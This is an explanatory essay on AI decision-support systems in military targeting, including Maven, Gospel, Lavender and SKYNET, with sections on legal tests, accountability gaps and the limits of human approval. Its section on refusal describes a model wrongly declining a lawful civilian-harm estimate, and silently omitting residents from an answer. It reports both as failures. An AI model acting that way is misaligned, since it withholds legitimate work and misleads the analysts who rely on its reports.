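# AI in military and intelligence targeting: accountability gaps and refusal by AI systems

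## How a strike decision is made, and what accountability means

Military targeting is the process of deciding what to attack, in what order and how. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. The software sifts intercepted messages and satellite images, proposes and ranks targets, and suggests weapons. Well-known examples are Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) insists that people remain in charge. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes a department official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

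The value of that assurance depends on what the human does before a strike and on whether anybody has to answer for a bad one. Some of the newer software also contains general-purpose language models, which sometimes decline requests. This raises the questions of whether a model should ever decline military work and who may decide when, which did not arise with older targeting databases.

### From an objective to a strike

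The procedure for a planned strike is public, at least in outline. NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine of November 2021, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both set out a targeting cycle of six phases, with small differences. The Pentagon has since revised the American text, in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but according to NDTV neither revision is public. This section therefore describes the published model, and current American practice may differ from it.

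Take an imaginary case: an army believes that its enemy keeps missile fuel in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

The cycle starts well before anyone looks at the warehouse. In NATO, the member governments approve broad sets of permissible targets through the North Atlantic Council, and the commander of the joint force then sets objectives and priorities. If the objective is to stop missile launches, analysts list the components of the enemy's missile force, including launchers, supply vehicles, command links, fuel stores and roads, which is how they come to consider the warehouse. A subordinate command, such as the one that runs the air force's part of the campaign, can then make a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. In the American process, staff nominate the warehouse first for study, which opens an electronic folder on it, and then for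 attack within a set period, once it has passed its checks.

Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information in the folder. If the commander worries that analysts have mistaken the building's function, or that civilians also use it, he can ask the wider intelligence agencies to vet the target. Under the 2018 American procedure, this vetting is optional, and an unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would overwhelm the agencies. The purpose of vetting is to make the risk and uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

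In the next step, validation, a board decides whether attacking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives, whether the law and the rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when it may use force) permit it, and whether the sources are credible. In NATO, the commander or a delegate chairs this board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on a certain munition. Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.

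Specialists then match a weapon to the building, and certified staff estimate the harm to the people and property around it. They use a standard, repeatable method, but the Joint Chiefs do not let the estimate alone determine whether to strike. If the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

A legal adviser should take part from the beginning and can ask for more intelligence, but does not approve anything. In NATO's words, "Commanders are responsible for targeting."

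Commanders normally approve targets as a list. Staff present a prioritised draft, which the commander accepts, rejects or amends. In NATO the approved list is a formal order to subordinate commands to attack. The warehouse may be one line among many, and the commander need not hear the details of each line. NATO provides for a briefing on the choice of weapon "if required", particularly where planners cannot remove the danger to civilians. Approving a list is different from examining a target, so the human who "approved the strike" may not be the person who examined the target.

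The unit carrying out the attack plans it in detail and confirms that the target is still what the staff identified. It must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is something else. Afterwards, intelligence staff assess the damage, including unintended damage, and recommend whether to strike again. NATO wants a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties at this stage. It also calls for formal records of decisions and any advice given, especially during target development and when the commander decides.

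All of this is deliberate targeting, where planners know of the target in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a launcher leaving the warehouse on a truck. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, select a weapon and get a decision, attack, and assess the result. The same general standards apply, but the staff may know much less about the target when they strike. If the launcher was completely unexpected, they have to fit target development and validation into the same few hours. For a small class of time-sensitive targets, the commander may knowingly accept more risk. Speed is a large part of AI's appeal here, and in its unpublished revision of April 2026 the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

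### Three legal rules, and what each one asks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, puts three main tests to the warehouse strike.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Most of this is a matter of fact, such as whether the building holds fuel, whether the fuel is the army's, and whether it is there today. These facts can change. A school, for example, can become a lawful target when soldiers take up position in it, and may stop being one when they leave. When doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, NATO presumes that it is civilian. Distinction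 still requires some judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a contribution. The United States includes contributions to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, a term that the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge is not in the treaty definitions.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The assessment uses facts and forecasts, such as how many people live nearby and how far the blast will carry, but comparing the harm with the advantage is a judgement because there is no common unit for measuring civilian deaths against, for example, a delayed missile launch.

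Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm excessive. Whether someone checked the target is a question of fact, but deciding whether a further check was feasible requires judgement. NATO takes "feasible" to mean practically possible in all the circumstances, given the information reasonably available at the time.

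Because of that last qualification, the legality of the strike depends on what the people involved knew and what they should reasonably have found out, not on whether the warehouse really held fuel. Civilian deaths therefore do not prove a violation, and an honest mistake can be lawful. To tell an honest mistake from a careless one, an investigator must learn what information the decision-makers had.

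Software can help with the facts, but in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) doubt that engineers can build safeguards for the proportionality judgement into a system. They hold that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and weighing civilian harm, whatever tool they use. This is the standard legal position, and doctrine on both sides of the Atlantic assumes it.

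### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. It can also describe a situation or forecast what may happen next (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, illustrates how such a system might be used. Analysts ask it for targets in an area, and it combines intercepts, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position, and the system returns a plan with a larger blast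 radius and a new harm estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the wording of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced. States have not agreed on an international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and some people include landmines in the category.

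An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Many officials have therefore treated decision support as less dangerous. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose last known revision was in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover software that only makes recommendations. They think this is a mistake because the software has already narrowed the choices before a person gets involved. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) reaches a similar view based on the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes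 treating the whole chain of software, from sensor feed to choice of target, as a weapon system. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the Department of Defense directive within 90 days.

Where the human stands is a separate matter from what the machine is. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The American Patriot air-defence missile can work either way. In manual mode the system detects and selects an incoming target and the operator decides whether to fire. In its "auto-fire" mode it engages without waiting for the operator, and a crew that watches and can intervene is then on the loop. The missile is the same in both modes, which is why Blanchard and Bruun doubt that anyone can sort such systems once and for all into support tools and autonomous weapons.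 (A buried landmine has nobody on the loop either.)

Official language often doesn't specify the human's role. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site. Either phrase could describe a person who approves each strike or one who monitors the system and can stop it. The Pentagon's April 2026 revision is more explicit, describing present systems in which a human initiates actions and envisaging later ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, though the official quoted above describes only the present arrangement.

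### Accountability and two kinds of gap

Suppose now that the warehouse held no fuel, that families had taken shelter in it, and that the strike killed them.

Accountability begins with an explanation of who nominated the building, what the sources were, what the software recommended, who checked it, and what the commander knew. An investigator can reconstruct the decision from the decision record, which consists of the stored data, software version, outputs and human actions. Somebody then has to answer for the decision by giving reasons to a person or body with the standing to judge them, such as a superior officer, a court or a parliament. The last step is sanction or repair. A court may convict, an army may dismiss an officer or change its procedures, and a state may compensate the survivors. Repair is not automatic, even in written policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that incidental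 civilian death at or near a military target does not by itself give cause for redress.

One form of accountability can occur without the others. For example, a ministry can pay a family without telling it what happened, or an inquiry can reconstruct the whole sequence of events without any officer losing their post.

An accountability gap exists when harm was done and nobody can be made to explain it, answer for it or repair it. The responsibility gap is a narrower claim from philosophy that no person meets the conditions for being morally responsible for what a machine did, usually because nobody could foresee or control it. The two are distinct, though people often confuse them. If an officer approved the strike on the warehouse without reading the folder and the army then classified the file, the officer is plainly blameworthy, but there is still an accountability gap. A state could also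 investigate, apologise and pay for a machine error that no individual could have foreseen, which would close the accountability gap without settling whether there was a responsibility gap.

Targeting doctrine tries to prevent both by making the commander the responsible person, and NATO adds that individuals are responsible at all levels, up to government. It is harder to say whether criminal law and the law of state responsibility can enforce this responsibility. But a rule about who is responsible only identifies a person, which is of limited use to an investigator if nobody can find out what that person saw.

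### What counts as refusal

Refusal means that an AI model declines to do all or part of what it was asked. It became a practical matter for armed forces when companies put general-purpose language models into decision-support systems. Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

An analyst might ask such a model how many people probably sleep in the houses around the warehouse, and the model might reply that it cannot assist with an attack. If the request was lawful and legitimate, this is a false refusal, and a perverse one, because the answer would have gone into the estimate of civilian harm. A partial refusal, in which the model describes the roads but leaves out the residents without saying so, might be worse, because the analyst may not notice. A refusal, in which a system declines a person's request, is the opposite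 of an override, which is a person's power to reject, stop or reverse what a system recommends or does.

A supplier's contract limits are separate from a model's own refusals. Many suppliers state in a usage policy, which forms part of the contract, what customers may not do with a model. People write and negotiate these terms before anyone uses the system, and others enforce them by complaining, suing or ending the service. The terms bind the customer whatever the model does. A model may carry out a request that the contract forbids, or decline one that the contract plainly allows.

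A model's refusal is quite different from a soldier's disobedience. A soldier has a personal duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one that any reasonable person would recognize as illegal. A court can punish a soldier for obeying such an order, and a court-martial can examine a soldier's reasons for refusing an order and punish the refusal if it was wrong. A model has no such duty and can't be tried, so the people who could answer for its refusal are those who trained it, bought it and put it into the targeting cell.

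## How AI systems produce a target nomination

In the imaginary warehouse case, analysts began with the commander's objective and worked down to a building. Targeting software often starts with the data instead. It searches sensor and archive data about an area for objects or people that resemble known targets. Staff then check whether any of the results serve the objective. The resulting target nominations therefore depend on the data and the model as well as on the commander's aims.

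Armed forces keep most details of these systems secret, and real products merge or skip steps, so the sequence below is a general one.

### From sensor to screen

Target nomination starts with data collection. Satellites and drones supply images and video, radar supplies the positions of moving objects, and interception supplies calls, messages and handset locations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also lists weather and supply reports, planning documents, social media posts and military chat. Software turns all this into records, most of them with a time and a place. A record can be out of date, or it can be accurate about something other than what the analyst needs to know. For example, an intercept locates a handset, but the analyst wants to know where its owner is. If a warehouse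 guard lends his phone to his brother, the record gives the phone's correct location, but an analyst who relies on it to locate the guard will be wrong.

The images then go to a detection model trained on labelled pictures. In each new frame, the model draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Someone has to set the minimum score for reporting a detection. A lower threshold finds more trucks but also mislabels more other objects as trucks. These models work best on scenes that resemble their training pictures. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, as summarised at second hand in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed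 in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as further difficulties. Neither source defines "accuracy", so it is unclear whether the errors were mostly missed objects or false detections.

A strike can also kill civilians when the model's detection is correct. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that Maven's model picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he told the truth, the model correctly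 detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging that vehicle hostile, which a detection model does not do.

Fusion combines records that seem to concern the same person or place into a single profile. The software might link the truck in the image to a phone that was in the same place at the same minute, the phone to a name in an intelligence file, and the warehouse where the truck stopped to an entry in a database of military sites. One wrong link can attach an innocent man's movements to a militant's name, and the finished profile may show no sign of the error. Outdated entries also cause mistakes. If the database still lists the warehouse as a fuel depot three years after the army moved out, every truck that stops there looks like a fuel truck.

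Fusion can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose two sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. If the second source copied the first, both are wrong in 10% of cases, but the analyst still sees two sources in agreement.

The software next scores or ranks the profiles. An object's score may reflect the commander's priorities, so that a launcher ranks above a lorry. A person's score may measure how closely they resemble known militants. Engineers give a model the files of those militants, let it find features that distinguish them, such as whom they call, how often they change phones and where they spend the night, and rate everybody else on those features. The output is a ranked list, and someone must choose the cutoff. Any mistakes in the original files carry over into the scores. Accidental resemblances also affect them,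 so a journalist who interviews militants can score highly because they have the same contacts as a militant.

A language model may then summarize a profile or answer an analyst's questions about it. It can invent details or omit them. For example, it may shorten "possibly used for fuel storage until 2023" to "fuel storage site", and an analyst who reads only the summary won't know that the use was uncertain.

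Finally, the nomination appears on a screen. In Maven, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. Staff can approve, reject or reorder the entries, and in some systems the software also drafts and sends the message that assigns a target to a unit. Unless the designers display the model's confidence score, a box looks the same whether that score was very high or barely over the threshold. If the model missed a clinic behind a warehouse, no box marks the clinic.

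These errors accumulate. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, all five are right only 77% of the time. A later check can catch an earlier mistake if the person checking looks at something other than the earlier step's output.

### The Maven Smart System

"Maven" can refer to a Pentagon project or a software product. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 and had contractors build image-recognition models for drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests over its role, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software, which combines various data feeds in one display where staff can work on targets.

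The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, whose history is the subject of CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. In a speech reported by MeriTalk (2024), John Cogbill, a general in the corps, said the original idea was to take in surveillance data from a wide area, use machine learning to identify potential targets, and send those digitally to a unit that could fire. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that the first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, however, the system was central to the corps' targeting. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and all American combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in each region) held licences by early 2026.

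The current product covers most of the stages above. Its detection component can process hundreds of kilometres of imagery at once and feeds the objects it finds into a tool for managing targets, according to a Palantir product sheet cited by theiceman in *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*. Another tool recommends which bombers and munitions to assign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described selecting a target as "Left click, right click, left click" when he demonstrated the system in 2026.

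The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people used it to do work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say this happened in 2022, citing a study by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Frank Whitworth, the admiral who then ran the agency in charge of Project Maven, went further and said that the smaller team had outperformed the larger one. Both versions concern workload and staff numbers, and neither gives the share of nominations that were correct in 2003 or 2022, so they don't show whether targeting became more or less accurate.

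It is also hard to say how much of the saving comes from AI. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET's description of the process without Maven as "manual and riddled with inefficiencies". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sparing staff from typing the same information into several systems as one function of such software. An army could save many staff that way without any machine learning.

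Sources disagree on whether Maven can already make 1,000 decisions an hour. Airwars attributes the claim that it can to Whitworth, whereas the CSET report that Army Times quotes calls this rate the "ultimate goal". At that rate, 20 people sharing the decisions equally would each have 72 seconds per decision.

Claude reportedly ran inside the Maven Smart System, and Airwars wrote in March 2026 that American forces were using the two together to assist targeting in Iran. Other press reports from that war said the combined system suggested, located and prioritised targets, over 1,000 of which the United States struck in the first 24 hours. These reports do not establish that Claude chose any of the targets. Maven also contains image models and ranking tools, and the public accounts do not separate Claude's role from theirs. Summarising intelligence files and ranking targets would both count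 as supporting targeting, but ranking has far more influence on who gets attacked.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) looks for buildings and equipment. It searches surveillance data for things that resemble known enemy sites and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that in the war of May 2021 "this machine" produced 100 targets a day, up from 50 a year in Gaza previously. He was describing a whole targeting directorate, which included hundreds of officers and soldiers, as a machine, although writers often attribute the figure to the Gospel alone. By a later count, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel.

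The Jewish Institute for National Security of America's review of the 2021 war identified a flaw in the Gospel's training data. The data included targets but not places that analysts had examined and cleared, because the military had thrown those files away. Without such examples, a model has little basis for rejecting a potential target.

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used the Lavender software to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts +972 shared with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024). At one point the list held 37,000 men whom the software had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. It did not require them to examine the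 raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked a name, according to the extract in Longreads (2024), and one officer said he usually confirmed only that the target was male. Two of the officers said the army typically attacked low-ranking suspects with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house, in which case one misidentification could kill a family.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account, calling some of the claims baseless and saying that others reflected a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law. The IDF said that none of its AI systems identifies terrorists or predicts who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts current information about members of armed groups, and denied that the database is a list of people the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts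 to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

Nover, in *Israel’s lethal AI*, observed that the IDF did not deny that Lavender exists, and the IDF's and the officers' accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. A database that connects people to Hamas by cross-referencing sources could well have supplied the names the officers worked from. The main question is whether analysts then examined each name for themselves. Both sides could be telling the truth, because the IDF described what the directives require and the officers described what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems, but still concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more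 for speed than for accuracy.

### What "90% accurate" could mean

Lavender's reported accuracy comes from a manual check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, according to the copy of the +972 article on iSideWith. Read literally, this implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list had no such affiliation, if the sample was representative and the rate held.

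But "90% accurate" might also mean that a system finds 90% of the militants in a population, or that it classifies 90% of all people correctly. Newspapers and officials rarely specify which, and the three figures can differ widely for the same system.

A little algebra shows why. Take a population of N people and let p be the share who are real targets. The system flags a share s of the real targets (its detection rate) and a share f of everybody else (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags s·p·N people correctly and f·(1−p)·N people wrongly. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and N cancels out:

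share of flagged people who are real targets = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

In a hypothetical territory with one million adults, 2% are fighters. The software correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the other adults.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Others | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |
| Total | 37,600 | 962,400 | 1,000,000 |

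Only 48% of the flagged people are fighters. Non-fighters outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among fighters. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the system finds 90% of fighters, or that it classifies 98% of the population correctly, although software that flagged nobody would also classify 98% correctly. The example is not an estimate of Lavender's performance, and the total number of people flagged is close to Lavender's 37,000 only by coincidence.

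The engineers could make 90% of the flags correct in this territory by cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.2%. Alternatively, the army could search a narrower group. If it ran the same software on a group in which 20% of people were fighters, 92% of the flags would be correct. Staff could also raise the share to 90% by reviewing the flags, if they caught nine out of ten wrong ones and kept all the right ones. Checking only that a suspect is male would not remove any of the wrongly flagged men.

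Even read literally, the Lavender figure covers only affiliation with Hamas, and a person can have a link to Hamas without being someone the law allows an army to attack. The sources in Longreads said the system occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militants. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes. The rate also applies only to the list as it stood when they took the sample. An army that wants more targets can lower the cut-off score, and the names this adds will usually be more doubtful.

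### SKYNET

Published figures for SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, allow a similar calculation. The NSA analysed Pakistani mobile-phone records to find al-Qaeda couriers, rating phone users by their travel and calling patterns. Its leaked slides on the programme became public in 2015. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers (s = 0.5), one version of the software had a false-alarm rate of 0.18% and a better version had a rate of 0.008%.

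At these rates, the first version would wrongly flag about 99,000 of the roughly 55 million people in the records, and the better version about 4,400. The figure of 15,000 reported in the press for the better version comes from multiplying 0.008% by the whole population of Pakistan, including people whose phone records the NSA did not have.

The slides did not give p, the share of phone users who really were couriers, so the formula's result depends on a guess. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million users, the software would find 500. About 0.5% of the first version's flags would be correct, and about 10% of the better version's. Half of the better version's flags would be correct only if there were about 8,800 couriers.

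The rates are uncertain because the NSA tested the software on only seven known couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phone users. Among those 100,000 users, 0.008% is eight people, and chance alone could easily have halved or doubled that number. One of the highest scorers in the slides was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. The NSA had labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. None of this shows that the United States killed anyone based on a SKYNET score. The leaked slides concern a search for couriers, and analysts may have treated a high score only as a reason to look further.

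### Whether AI reduces civilian harm

AI could plausibly spare civilians. A model may spot people whom a tired analyst overlooks, and faster paperwork could leave more time for checking. Bot Mutiny reports that a Palantir spokesperson told reporters Maven's "superior technology" was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Israeli military has also said that its tools help limit harm to non-combatants. Testing these claims would require comparing civilian casualties in strikes with and without AI, under similar conditions. Neither Palantir's statement nor the studies of Maven's efficiency includes that comparison.

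The nearest thing to a test is a study of Somalia by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Manson's finding that the US military introduced Maven's models at Baledogle, a Somali airbase, in December 2017. It compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The counts are from Bot Mutiny, and deaths per strike is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

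| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for roughly 19.

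This doesn't show that Maven caused either increase. President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" earlier in 2017. His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Amnesty International dated the surge in strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, and counted more strikes in the rest of that year than in the previous five years combined. Part of the surge therefore falls in the "before" period, so splitting the years at the rule change would give a different comparison.

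The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that because several forces operate in Somalia, broad inclusion criteria that help catch covert American strikes may also attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. By contrast, The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations there. If that were true, there would be almost no harm for AI to increase or reduce. The study also could not separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which did. Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and claims only that there is no evidence of a reduction in harm.

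That narrower claim holds up. Maven may have prevented some deaths in Somalia while looser rules caused more, but the data can neither rule this out nor support it. The study also covers the earliest models, so it provides little evidence of how well the 2026 software detects objects.

The arithmetic does apply to later wars. Advocates usually cite precision, which concerns the harm done by each strike, but armies most often report gains in speed, which allow more strikes. A more precise army can therefore kill more civilians than a less precise one if it strikes more often. When the number of strikes rises from 64 to 153, for example, deaths per strike must fall by 58% to keep the total the same.

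Better evidence would require armed forces to know which of their strikes used AI. In February 2024 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said machine learning had helped find the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the targeting had used it, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85.

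## What human approval guarantees and what it does not

On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the American war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on X that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same post, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, he said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking whether people review the AI's output and "at what point" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026).

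Cooper's assurance would be true whether an officer spent an hour on a target's file or glanced at it for five seconds. An approval step guarantees some things in either case, but it catches mistakes only under certain conditions.

### What any approval step secures

Suppose the army in the warehouse case requires an officer to approve each strike. If the strike goes wrong, an investigator has a named person to question first. But commanders often approve a whole list, so that person may not be the one who knows most, and may be blamed for a mistake they had little chance of spotting.

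Requiring human approval also lets someone stop a strike by not signing, which is much easier than stopping a system that is already acting.

Finally, human approval means that someone has to make the legal judgement of whether the military advantage justifies the expected civilian deaths. The approver can also ask whether a lawful strike is a good idea. British doctrine divides these questions between two advisers, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. The legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and the policy adviser says whether it should. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is in a compound close to an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but he is in secret talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end them. A detection model would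 correctly identify the compound but would have no information about the talks.

The approval procedure gives an army all this even if the officer is tired or badly informed. It does not guarantee that the officer will notice that families are sheltering in the warehouse.

### The critics' case

At a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing in the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah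 Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or a supplier.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing issued three months earlier for United Nations talks, starts from the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. These rules assume that the people who plan and approve attacks can exercise judgement, which takes training, information, time and suitable procedures. Human Rights Watch argues that AI can undermine all four, leaving the officer to apply the law to a picture of the situation that may be wrong and that they cannot test. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have adopted safeguards.

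Other critics list similar requirements. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds that reviewers need authority and institutional support. Khyati Singh's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) asks whether the operator can explain why the system recommended the target, has time for a legal assessment, and remains free to reject the recommendation.

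Together, these lists give four conditions for a review to catch errors: time, independent information, competence and the freedom to say no. Cooper's statement does not conflict with them. The dispute is about whether armed forces can meet them at the speed they want from AI.

### Time

Suppose that 20 people, each working one 12-hour shift, had to check the 1,000 targets that American forces reportedly struck on the first day of the war with Iran. These staffing figures are illustrative, though 20 is the size of the team in the best-known claim about Maven. The team would work 240 hours in total, which allows 14.4 minutes of one person's time per target. If two people had to check every target, each would have 7.2 minutes.

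War on the Rocks gives a much shorter time for the same day, about 86 seconds per decision. That figure divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes, which assumes that one officer approved them all, working around the clock. With ten people on duty at any moment, each would have 14.4 minutes per decision. The shorter figure may apply to the commander and the longer one to the staff at the same headquarters.

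Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm that a recent image shows a radar on an empty hilltop, but it is probably not enough to find out who sleeps in the houses around the warehouse. Staff can divide their time unevenly, for example by spending five minutes on each of 900 simple targets and 99 minutes on each of the other 100. But somebody must first work out which 100 need the extra time, and a mistaken nomination may look ordinary.

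The calculation underestimates the time available to check some targets. An army that plans a campaign for months can check its first day's targets well in advance, although those checks may be out of date by the time the aircraft take off. For other targets, the calculation overestimates the time because it doesn't allow for meals, meetings or handovers. It fits best where staff must find and check targets during the fighting.

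Whether haste excuses a poor check is partly a legal question. Human Rights Watch accepts that what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, but argues that an army that chooses a fast method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time as its excuse. This argument is persuasive when the army could have waited, as with a warehouse that will still be there next week. It is less persuasive when the enemy forces a quick decision. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, another hour of checking could also lead to civilian deaths.

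### Independent information

Extra time does little good if the reviewer spends it reading the same record that misled the software.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 nominations (5%) are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of those. They stop 40, and 10 get through. These rates are invented, but the 80% depends on reviewers having evidence that the software did not use, such as a new photograph or a source in the town.

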